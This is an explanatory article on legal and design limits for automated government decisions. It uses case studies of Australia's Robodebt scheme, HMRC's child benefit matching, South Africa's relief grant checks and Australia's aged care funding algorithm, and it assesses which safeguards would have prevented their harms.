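# Limits on decisions made by AI systems in government and security

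## What limits on automated decisions are and what makes them legitimate

An automated decision is a decision that software produces about a person or a target. Governments use such decisions to calculate benefits, cancel visas and pick out faces in a crowd. Limits on them are the laws, rules and design features that keep software from making some decisions, attach duties to other decisions, or stop a machine from acting beyond a set range. Most limits aim to prevent errors, but people can also reasonably ask what right a government has to decide, because they cannot switch to another one. Legitimacy is the quality that gives those who have the power to decide the right to do so.

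### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government software into five types:

- **Hand-coded systems** follow rules that programmers wrote, like the platforms that check eligibility for benefits in Florida and Texas.
- **Glass-box systems** learn their rules from past data, but experts can still read the result. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and an auditor can see which facts raise the score.
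- **Black-box systems**, such as the neural networks used in face recognition, also learn from data, but not even experts can follow the path from input to result.
- **General-purpose systems** are black boxes trained on broad data, usually by an outside company, which an agency then adapts. Language models, which learn to predict text, belong here.
- **Agentic systems** connect such a model to software tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal.

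The legal questions are largely the same for all five. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses one term for both simple algorithms and AI and applies the same body of law to them (*The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, 2025). An English court asks whether the public body stayed within its legal powers, whether it followed a fair procedure, and whether its decision fell within the range of reasonable responses. None of these tests depends on whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network made the decision. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), likewise holds rule-based and learning systems to the same four principles of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency.

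The type of software affects how hard it is to get these answers. A lawyer can read a fixed rule, although thousands of intersecting rules may be too much for any one person to follow. Auditors of a black box have to test it with cases and examine the outputs. An agency that rents a language model may never have seen the training data, and the model can produce a fluent explanation that does not match the real basis of its output. Sales points out that English law obliges public bodies to show a court the material that explains their decisions, and that officials cannot explain a decision if they do not understand how the software reached it.

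Even simple software can be unsafe. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a coded rule that denies a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six consecutive months. The rule is easy to understand, but it could exclude women who took maternity leave.

### Degrees of automation

Software can take over more or less of a decision. Four degrees are enough for most purposes:

- **Decision support.** Software summarises a file, matches records or recommends a result, and an official weighs its output before deciding.
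- **Decision with human review.** Software produces the result, and a person checks it as a matter of routine, normally before it takes effect.
- **Decision with later appeal.** The result takes effect at once, and a person looks at it only if someone objects.
- **No human part.** Nobody checks the result beforehand, and nobody with the power to change it looks at it afterwards.

A decision is *solely automated* if it takes effect without a person having real influence on the result. This depends on what people do in practice, so a decision is still solely automated if an official approves every recommendation without reading it.

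A staffing problem can move a scheme from one degree of automation towards another. In 2024 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, ran a pilot that used Home Office travel records to find people who were claiming child benefit after moving abroad. Experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC then had to use temporary staff for the full rollout in August 2025. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, though some other early checks remained. Because HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, claimants now lost their payments before the main human check.

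### Five grounds of legitimacy

Legal authority comes before the other grounds because a public body has only the powers that law gives it. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, says that a system needs express permission in legislation if it makes a decision under a statute itself. Permission is harder to justify where the law gives an official discretion to judge what a particular case requires. Words such as "may" or "fit and proper person" usually signal discretion. Software that applies preset criteria to everyone can remove that discretion without anyone having decided to. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate any discretion without first getting independent legal advice.

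A fair procedure lets people give their side and then gives them reasons for the decision. Sales traces this to respect for people as responsible agents who should take part in decisions about themselves. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri adds that even accurate outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted (Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*). Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. That belief can be mistaken, since the public may accept an unlawful scheme or resent a lawful one. Reasons matter both to whether power is rightful and to whether people believe it is. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri would accept substitutes, such as published principles for the whole system, short letters in plain language and a predictable review process.

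Contestability means that the affected person can learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes what happened to "Mr D", who had won his appeal over a protection visa. A second tribunal division then noted that it had no jurisdiction, because the first had already dealt with his case. The immigration department recorded "no jurisdiction" without the explanation, and in October 2023 its system automatically cancelled his temporary visa. His lawyer sent in the tribunal's decision, but staff refused two fresh applications and told him that decisions could not be reviewed. Mr D could complain, but nobody would check the record, and his family went without income for over two months before a third application succeeded.

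Accountability requires an identifiable person or body who must answer for the decision and whom others can sanction or overrule. Australian drafters meet this requirement by naming an office-holder, often the head of a department, and treating the machine's decision as that person's own. Courts then know whom to hold responsible, but the office-holder does not have to review anything. HMRC did not do even this much for the child benefit scheme, which had no single senior official responsible for it.

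How accurate a system needs to be depends on what happens to the false positives, the cases it flags although the feature it looks for is absent. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the first rollout were ineligible claimants. Another 59% were eligible, or dropped out after payroll checks. That 38% rate is tolerable for choosing whom to write to, since HMRC's other child benefit checks find ineligible claims about half the time, but it is a very weak reason to stop a family's money before making enquiries.

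Some writers hold that certain automated decisions would still be illegitimate even with all of this in place, because only a person may make them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls these decisions the "non-delegable core".

An automated decision can be based on accurate facts and still be illegitimate. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so that someone would also consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. But nobody changed the software. An official still judged the excuse and recorded the failure, and the system then cancelled the payment automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations,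 which affected 964 people, unlawful. Even if every recorded fact was right, the cancellations would still be illegitimate, because nobody made the judgement that the law required.

In Britain, universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, is capped unless the claimant earns enough in a calendar month. In 2019 the threshold was £569.23, a twelfth of a year's pay for someone working 16 hours a week at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. Ms Pantellerisco, a single mother and home carer, worked exactly those hours at that rate. But her employer paid her every four weeks, and four weeks' wages came to only £525.44, so the system capped her benefit in eleven monthly periods out of twelve.

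The High Court ruled for Ms Pantellerisco in 2020, according to *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* by the Child Poverty Action Group, which brought the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2021, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2022. The appeal judges reasoned that an exception would break the principle of counting money actually received in the month and would make assessments less workable. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had found the system irrational for claimants whose monthly payday moved when it fell on a weekend, so that two salaries landed in one assessment period. Ms Pantellerisco's treatment is lawful, but it is hard to call it correct when measured against the work on which the threshold is based.

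### Kinds of error, and why software repeats them

A *wrong rule* is an instruction that does not match the law or its purpose, like the cancellation software that still treated "may" as "must". *Wrong data* means false or incomplete information about a case. HMRC's travel records showed bookings, not departures, and the families it wrongly suspected included one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, the news site The Detail reported in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. A *wrong prediction* can occur even when the data are true and the program runs as designed. Amazon scrapped a recruiting model that had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges. *Wrong use by people* includes staff refusing to check Mr D's file and New York City launching a business-advice chatbot without testing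 it enough on local law. The chatbot then wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Real failures often combine several of these problems, which need different remedies. A careful reviewer with access to a second record can catch wrong data, but will miss a wrong rule if the office manual contains it too.

Clerks make all these mistakes too, but a program is more likely to repeat the same mistake across many cases. If clerks decide 10,000 cases independently, with a 2% chance of error in each, about 200 decisions will be wrong, and the total will nearly always lie between 160 and 240. If a program instead has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, the expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. Real faults tend to affect only cases that share some feature, but they affect nearly all of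 those cases. For example, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared in the matching system as emigrants.

Clerks share manuals and prejudices too, and one bad instruction can mislead a whole office. But some clerks will question it or apply it differently, and two neighbours who get different results have a reason to complain. Software that applies the same rule to everyone removes that warning. The Australian cancellations continued for more than two years, and the agencies' own quality checks never caught them. Sales warns of illegality "on massive scales" and cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that assumed people earned their income evenly over time.

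Errors that an automated system repeats can be easier to repair, because one correction reaches every case. Once HMRC restored a simplified payroll check, it could reinstate some payments automatically. Witnesses to an Australian Senate inquiry, whose evidence appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, disagreed about how well this works for bias. The computer scientist Anton van den Hengel argued that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. A national research centre on automated decisions replied that attempts to control bias in outputs have not yet proved effective. Language models complicate this further, since the same input can yield different outputs. Their errors may vary from case to case, as clerks' errors do, but every copy of a model has the same underlying tendencies.

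### Restrictions and the bodies that set them

Some limits ban the use of software for a particular purpose. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, forbids some systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The Law Council of Australia argued in the Senate inquiry that only humans should make certain government decisions, but said administrative law still needs a principled way to identify those decisions.

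Conditions permit a use but attach duties to it, such as testing, notice and review. When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything. From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that significantly affect people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) takes another condition from American administrative law, which lets Congress hand power to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Conditions fail when nobody carries them out. The Australian statute of 2022 that turned "must" into "may" also ordered the head of the employment department to issue digital protections for job seekers, but none existed more than three years later.

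Technical constraints determine what a system can do. For example, a form may not close until the official has typed in reasons, or software may enforce a weekly limit on new cases. HMRC at first limited its restarted scheme to 50 new cases a week. Such a limit reduces how far a fault can spread before someone notices. Constraints can also wrongly restrict officials, as when the Australian cancellation system left them no step at which to use the discretion Parliament had given them.

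Five kinds of body set these restrictions. Legislatures can ban a use, authorise it or attach binding duties. Courts rule case by case, usually after the harm has occurred, although Sales argues that their rulings also guide later officials. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had left too much to individual officers in deciding where to use live face recognition and whom to look for. The executive writes guidance for its own departments, which is flexible but often unenforceable. International bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, publish principles that governments then adopt. Suppliers decide what their models will do before any agency signs a contract, and Abiri objects that no political community authorised them to write such rules.

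Fairly junior managers within the executive may end up setting the limit that matters most. HMRC dropped its payroll check through an operational decision. The cross-government board had approved the wider rollout based on a pilot that included the check, but it had never required HMRC to report such a change.

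## Robodebt and the debts raised by an unlawful calculation

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid out welfare benefits, devised Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, and Cabinet adopted it. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the commission's summary of its report, Holmes found that the scheme's main calculation gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

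### How averaging produced debts

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The department held the fortnightly earnings that recipients had declared, while the tax office held annual totals from employers. Robodebt compared the two in four steps:

1. Software matched the earnings a recipient had declared in a past year with the tax office's total.
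2. If the tax figure was higher, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to confirm it or correct it with payslips or bank statements.
3. If the recipient did not answer, or could not document each fortnight, the tax figure was spread evenly over the period, in the simplest case over all 26 fortnights of the year.
4. The benefit was recalculated from these averages, and the department demanded the difference as a debt.

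Staff did much of this by hand after a pilot began in April 2015, and an online system took over most of the work in 2016. Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips more than five years old.

Someone might earn A$13,000 in ten fortnights of work, then lose the job and receive benefits for the other sixteen fortnights of the year. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. This person earned nothing while on benefits, so they correctly declared no income and owe nothing. Their tax and welfare records differ only because people don't have to declare wages to the welfare department when they aren't on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$500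 each. At that income the benefit should have been A$200 lower (half of the A$400 above the threshold), so the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the sixteen fortnights on benefits, for a false debt of A$3,200.

Averaging is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but for others it can overstate or understate a debt. For example, someone who draws benefits all year, earns A$200 in each of thirteen fortnights and earns nothing in the other thirteen should have their benefits reduced by A$50 in each working fortnight, or A$650 in total. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is at the threshold, so if they had hidden the wages, the system would miss the A$650 overpayment. Averaging was therefore least accurate for casual and seasonal workers, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

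Robodebt's calculation was unlawful because it made up a person's fortnightly income from an annual total. Australian social security law had long allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions, but it did not allow this method, whether a program or an official used it.

### The people, the money and the warnings

Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, paid or unpaid, against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). These figures imply an average demand of roughly A$4,300 per person and an average recovery of about A$2,000. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*,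 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of "more than 500,000 victims" without defining the term. Some of those affected went without food, and some died by suicide.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left this problem out. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes's finding that Kathryn Campbell, then head of the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading "but chose to stay silent". By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, and the Department of Social Services left that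 advice in draft.

Holmes named outside checks that had failed to hinder the scheme: the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner, the tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal services. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, reproduces the passage. Holmes also wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal foundation hidden.

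The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and the court made its declaration by consent, so no judge ruled on the scheme after a fully contested hearing. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone that month, and in 2020 it reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

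AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice chased for more than A$14,000, launched a separate class action. The New Daily puts the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments, which are due before the end of 2026. However, the company that financed the case has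 appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of all the debts it raised.

### Which restriction would have stopped it

The earliest barrier to the scheme was the existing requirement that it have legal authority. This barrier failed because the people who knew about the legal problem kept it from Cabinet. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommends that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and say whether the government's own solicitor agrees. This would have made the concealment much harder.

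But Parliament could have responded by legalising averaging. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford was asked to consider, in his expert *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), whether such a law would fit the long-standing policy of encouraging recipients to work part-time. It is hard to see how it could, since the worker in the example would then have legally owed A$3,200 for having held a job for part of the year.

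A test on known cases would have exposed the fault, whatever the legal advice. The department could have taken a few hundred past recipients with complete payslips and compared their benefits calculated from the payslips with those calculated from averaged income. The results for anyone who had worked only part of the year would have shown the problem at once. Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The Commission recommends that agencies document the assumptions behind expected savings and test new schemes with recipients in mind, but it sets no accuracy that a system must reach before launch. This seems a gap, because a department seeking savings may judge a pilot successful if it raises many debts, as averaging does.

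Human checking looks like a weaker safeguard, because staff did the averaging themselves in the scheme's first year, with the same results. A reviewer who sees only the annual total and the software's answer can confirm little more than that the division by 26 was correct. To find the error, the reviewer needs the payslips, or the time and power to get them from an employer, and the scheme saved money by leaving that work out. Staff can still notice that a rule makes no sense, and the Commission wanted managers to consult frontline workers while designing a programme and to have a process for answering their objections.

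A requirement to halt after lost appeals would have taken effect later, but it would not have depended on the department's honesty. When tribunal members set aside debts in 2017, the department accepted the loss in each case, did not appeal, and kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so other recipients could not use them. If the department had been required to stop averaging until it won an appeal, the question of whether averaging was lawful would have reached a higher tribunal or a court more than two years before the Amato case.

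The Commission recommends that agencies tell senior officials about significant rulings, that the tribunal publish them, and that staff not collect disputed debts unless a law expressly allows it. None of its 57 recommendations would require an agency to suspend a whole programme. Such a duty could let one mistaken tribunal member stop a lawful scheme, so several rulings on the same point, followed by a fast appeal, would be a safer trigger. Robodebt had neither the test, which was the cheapest of the four restrictions, nor the halt, which was the hardest to evade.

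### Reform after the Royal Commission

The Commission's broadest proposal was that the government consider one consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under it, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament the government had accepted both recommendations but had implemented neither by September 2026.

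The delay mattered because the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments were under way when the Royal Commission's report came out in July 2023. Community Legal Centres Australia warned then, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, that software was still making some decisions that left people without income.

The government consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records 41 submissions and only 20 survey replies. Half of the survey respondents wanted stricter rules for software than for people, 40% wanted the same rules, and none wanted laxer ones. The survey was too small and self-selected to represent the public, but the submissions contained similar requests, including that a person be able to intervene at several stages and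 that there be few exemptions.

Guidance for the officials who prepare new laws came sooner. The November 2025 version from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) called it good practice for legislation to require that people be notified when an automated system makes a decision about them. It also told agencies to consider leaving some functions unautomated, such as the review of earlier decisions. The office's March 2026 note requires legislation to expressly permit automation. It also tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department first and to take its advice before they ask to automate any discretion. On transparency, the note says only that drafters expect some requirements and that the department can supply the current ones.

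This guidance helps with new bills, but it is expressly not official policy. It probably would not have stopped Robodebt, because the department already had permission to use computers and the calculation involved no discretion.

In July 2026 the government listed a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies among its AI safety priorities and gave the work to the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland (Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). The announcement contained no draft rules. Meanwhile, a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate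 automated decision-making*). Experts at UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, accepted that people do not always decide better than machines, but said the bill "winds back many of the usual protections".

Outsiders often cannot tell where agencies use such systems. iTnews reports that the Information Commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with permission to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none published a policy on how they did it.

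Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. Its main limits, as described in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Parliament, and in Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), are these:

- Agencies may not automate unlawfully. The bill gives them no new power to automate, so the permission has to come from another law.
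- Agencies generally may not automate discretionary judgements, subject to specified exceptions.
- Agencies must assess the risks of significant automated action, with stronger controls on high-risk uses.
- Agencies must be open about where they use automation and explain automated decisions to the people affected.
- A person must oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them.
- People affected have a right to a fast review.

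The ban on automating discretion addresses the disability bill, and the override addresses an aged care tool that assessors could not overrule. Neither addresses the fault in Robodebt, which was a fixed calculation that involved no discretion. The ban on unlawful automation would have repeated a prohibition that officials were already ignoring. The duty to explain might have done more, because recipients would have known exactly what to dispute if their letters had included the sentence "we assumed you earned A$500 in every fortnight". The usefulness of a risk assessment also depends largely on whether it has to include a test against correct cases.

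The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to a press report on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The law firm Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the Privacy Act's forthcoming disclosure duty covers any computer program, even common office software, that does something substantially and directly related to a decision. But disclosure in a privacy policy does not give anyone a way to correct a wrong result.

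### South Africa's relief grant

Record matching can also go wrong when people apply for help. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to some eight million people. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications. The social security agency compared each application with government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and checked money coming into the applicant's bank account. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed (judgment by Twala, 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*).

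The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. As with averaging, officials used a figure that was easy to collect instead of the person's actual income. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal, and the state's lawyers conceded in the High Court that this made appeals too narrow.

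The scale of wrongful exclusion is uncertain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so the fall does not measure error. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two organisations that brought the case put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed. Both figures come from one side of the case. The 99% rejection rate is weak evidence of accuracy because applicants are not allowed to submit new evidence on appeal, though it could in principle mean that nearly all the first decisions were right.

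In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala found several of the regulations unconstitutional. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting one-off payments and gifts as income, and to raise the grant and the income limit progressively. Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025) notes that unsuccessful applicants must also be able to present new evidence on appeal. The regulations expressly authorised the bank and database checks, whereas Australian law never expressly authorised averaging, so the court had to test the rules themselves against the constitutional right to social assistance.

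The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the social development department and the agency argued that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" in a system with about 15 million people (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Counsel accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. The judges asked why people who cannot afford a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, and the government has put its plan for a permanent basic income on hold until it does (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

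## The aged care algorithm that Australian assessors cannot overrule

Australian law obliges aged care officials to accept what the software calculates, whereas Robodebt's averaging had no basis in law. In July 2024, the federal government launched the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire with an algorithm attached. Since 1 November 2025, the tool has determined how much publicly funded home care an older person can get under the Support at Home programme. A trained assessor fills in the questionnaire but cannot change the resulting funding level, even if it looks clinically wrong.

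### From interview to funding level

An assessment for ongoing home care has five steps:

1. An assessor interviews the older person about health, mobility, memory, daily tasks and circumstances. This can take three hours for someone with complex needs. Assessors do about 24% of these interviews by phone, officials told a Senate inquiry, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.
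2. The assessor enters the answers, adding results from one or more of 11 established clinical tests where they are relevant.
3. The software turns the answers into scores and applies rules that sort the person into one of eight funding levels, as Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category.
4. An "assessment delegate", who holds the legal power to make the decision, checks that the form describes the person accurately and issues the result.
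5. The assessor writes a support plan that fits the funding.

The lowest level is worth A$10,731 a year and the highest A$78,106. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, says in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* that a one-level mistake gives a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year too little or too much.

The funding algorithm has three layers. The first scores what the person can do, and the second scores how well their present help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complex than that of others with similar scores. The algorithm uses regression equations, which are formulas that weigh several facts to estimate a number. It is therefore far simpler than a language model, and an expert with all the rules and equations could work out a result by hand.

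Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use these notes, which feed only into the support plan. If an assessor writes that a man's wife is too ill to keep lifting him, and no fixed question captures that fact, it cannot affect his funding.

HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". This is true of the input, since assessors use clinical judgement when they choose the answers, but nobody judges the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, told the Senate inquiry that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person.

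### How assessors lost the override

Development began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could still override the result. Greg Pugh, who runs the home support division, told the inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, along with Support at Home and the new Aged Care Act.

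Early guidance said assessors would be able to override the tool, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that it scheduled the corrected manual for 31 October 2025, the day before the new rules began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept the level it set for ongoing home support.

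The override button stayed in the software. Anyone who pressed it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations that employ the assessors. So law and contracts limited what assessors could do, and the software could have recorded their disagreements without a new feature.

The department justified the change by citing section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each funding level and does not allow an assessor to assign a different level. Because of that section, an assessor may not depart from the result. But the government makes the Rules, so its reason for writing the section that way has to be one of policy.

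### Limited money and equal treatment

The policy reason is that aged care money is limited and people with similar needs should get similar amounts. Under the old system, Pugh said, the result often depended on where a person lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four levels, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

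The regional gap is better evidence than the unspent money, since people also leave funds unused when they cannot find a care worker or are saving for a crisis. Some areas have older or sicker populations, but the difference in health would have to be very large to explain a share of 60%. Both figures come from a system in which assessors had wide discretion from the start, so they do not show how much results would vary if assessors began with the algorithm's level and had to justify any change.

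The department also relies on the amount of data behind the tool. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments in three months, and the department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the funding algorithm.

Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data from the 2023 trial for the department and found that assessors rarely used some of the clinical tests. Fewer than 3% of participants took the depression test or either of the two incontinence tests, probably because few met the criteria. In the first half of the trial, assessors also seldom used the memory tests, including one designed for Indigenous people, until the department reminded them. The department nevertheless told assessors that they could not override results for Indigenous clients, and advised them to consider culturally appropriate tests instead.

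Taylor Fry did not examine the algorithm built on these data. It said that whether the system worked well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside the scope of its review. It also said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding, and it based its opinion partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final decision. Its review therefore gives little support to the way the government later used the tool.

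Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that health officials later said there had been no audit of the final algorithm and no consultation on it. According to Liao, senators also heard that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The 2023 trial does not contradict this, because it gathered answers for building an algorithm. A trial of the finished algorithm would have compared the levels it assigned with the care people turned out to need.

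### Hidden rules, component errors and individual need

Swerissen argues that the best way to build an assessment tool is to assess many people, record the care they then receive, and check whether it leads to good results. His main objection is the lack of public evidence that the department did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person who gave certain answers would need. An algorithm built this way can at best reproduce the experts' estimates, and Swerissen warns that its funding levels may be systematically lower than experts would choose.

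He also argues that the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. If each test had a 5% chance of a wrong result, and the errors were independent, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹), compared with 14% for someone who took three. But one wrong result does not necessarily move a person to another level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The argument is a good reason to measure the whole tool's accuracy, but it does not establish that it is low.

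Secrecy made the tool harder to check. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". In the same email, the official noted that the Rules contained only the first two layers and left out the regression equations. People who wanted to appeal often did not know which answers had led to their level, so they could not tell whether to dispute an answer, a score or the rule itself.

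The questionnaire mostly records how people are on the day, which creates a different problem for those whose needs change quickly. Motor neurone disease can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within months. In April 2026 the patient group MND Australia said in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the system was harming its members. On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly missed the urgency of their cases.

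This kind of exception treats everyone with the diagnosis alike, so decisions stay consistent. But it helps only people whose condition the government has already noticed. Someone with a rare disease, or an unusual combination of common ones, has to wait until the government makes another exception.

### What the review figures measure

An older person can ask the department to reconsider a funding decision within 28 days of receiving it. The department received 989 requests for review in roughly the first seven months, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times as many a month. By early June 2026 it had finalised 606 of them. Liao gives these outcomes:

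| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

Reviewers reached a listed decision on the merits in 224 cases and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59%. People ask for a review when they think a decision is wrong, so their cases are not typical, and the 59% cannot be taken as the tool's overall error rate. If assessors completed 100,000 assessments in those seven months, slightly below the pace of 2024–25, the 132 changed decisions would be about one in 760. This figure is no better as an error rate, because many people with a wrong result never ask for a review. They may be too ill, or not know what level would be right.

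The 215 withdrawn requests add more uncertainty, because the share of wrong decisions among these cases would fall to 30% if all 215 concerned correct decisions and rise to 79% if all concerned wrong ones. At an earlier Senate hearing, officials had reported 24 changed decisions among 181 finalised reviews, or 13%. The 181 may include withdrawn and invalid requests. Counting such requests, the June figure is 22%.

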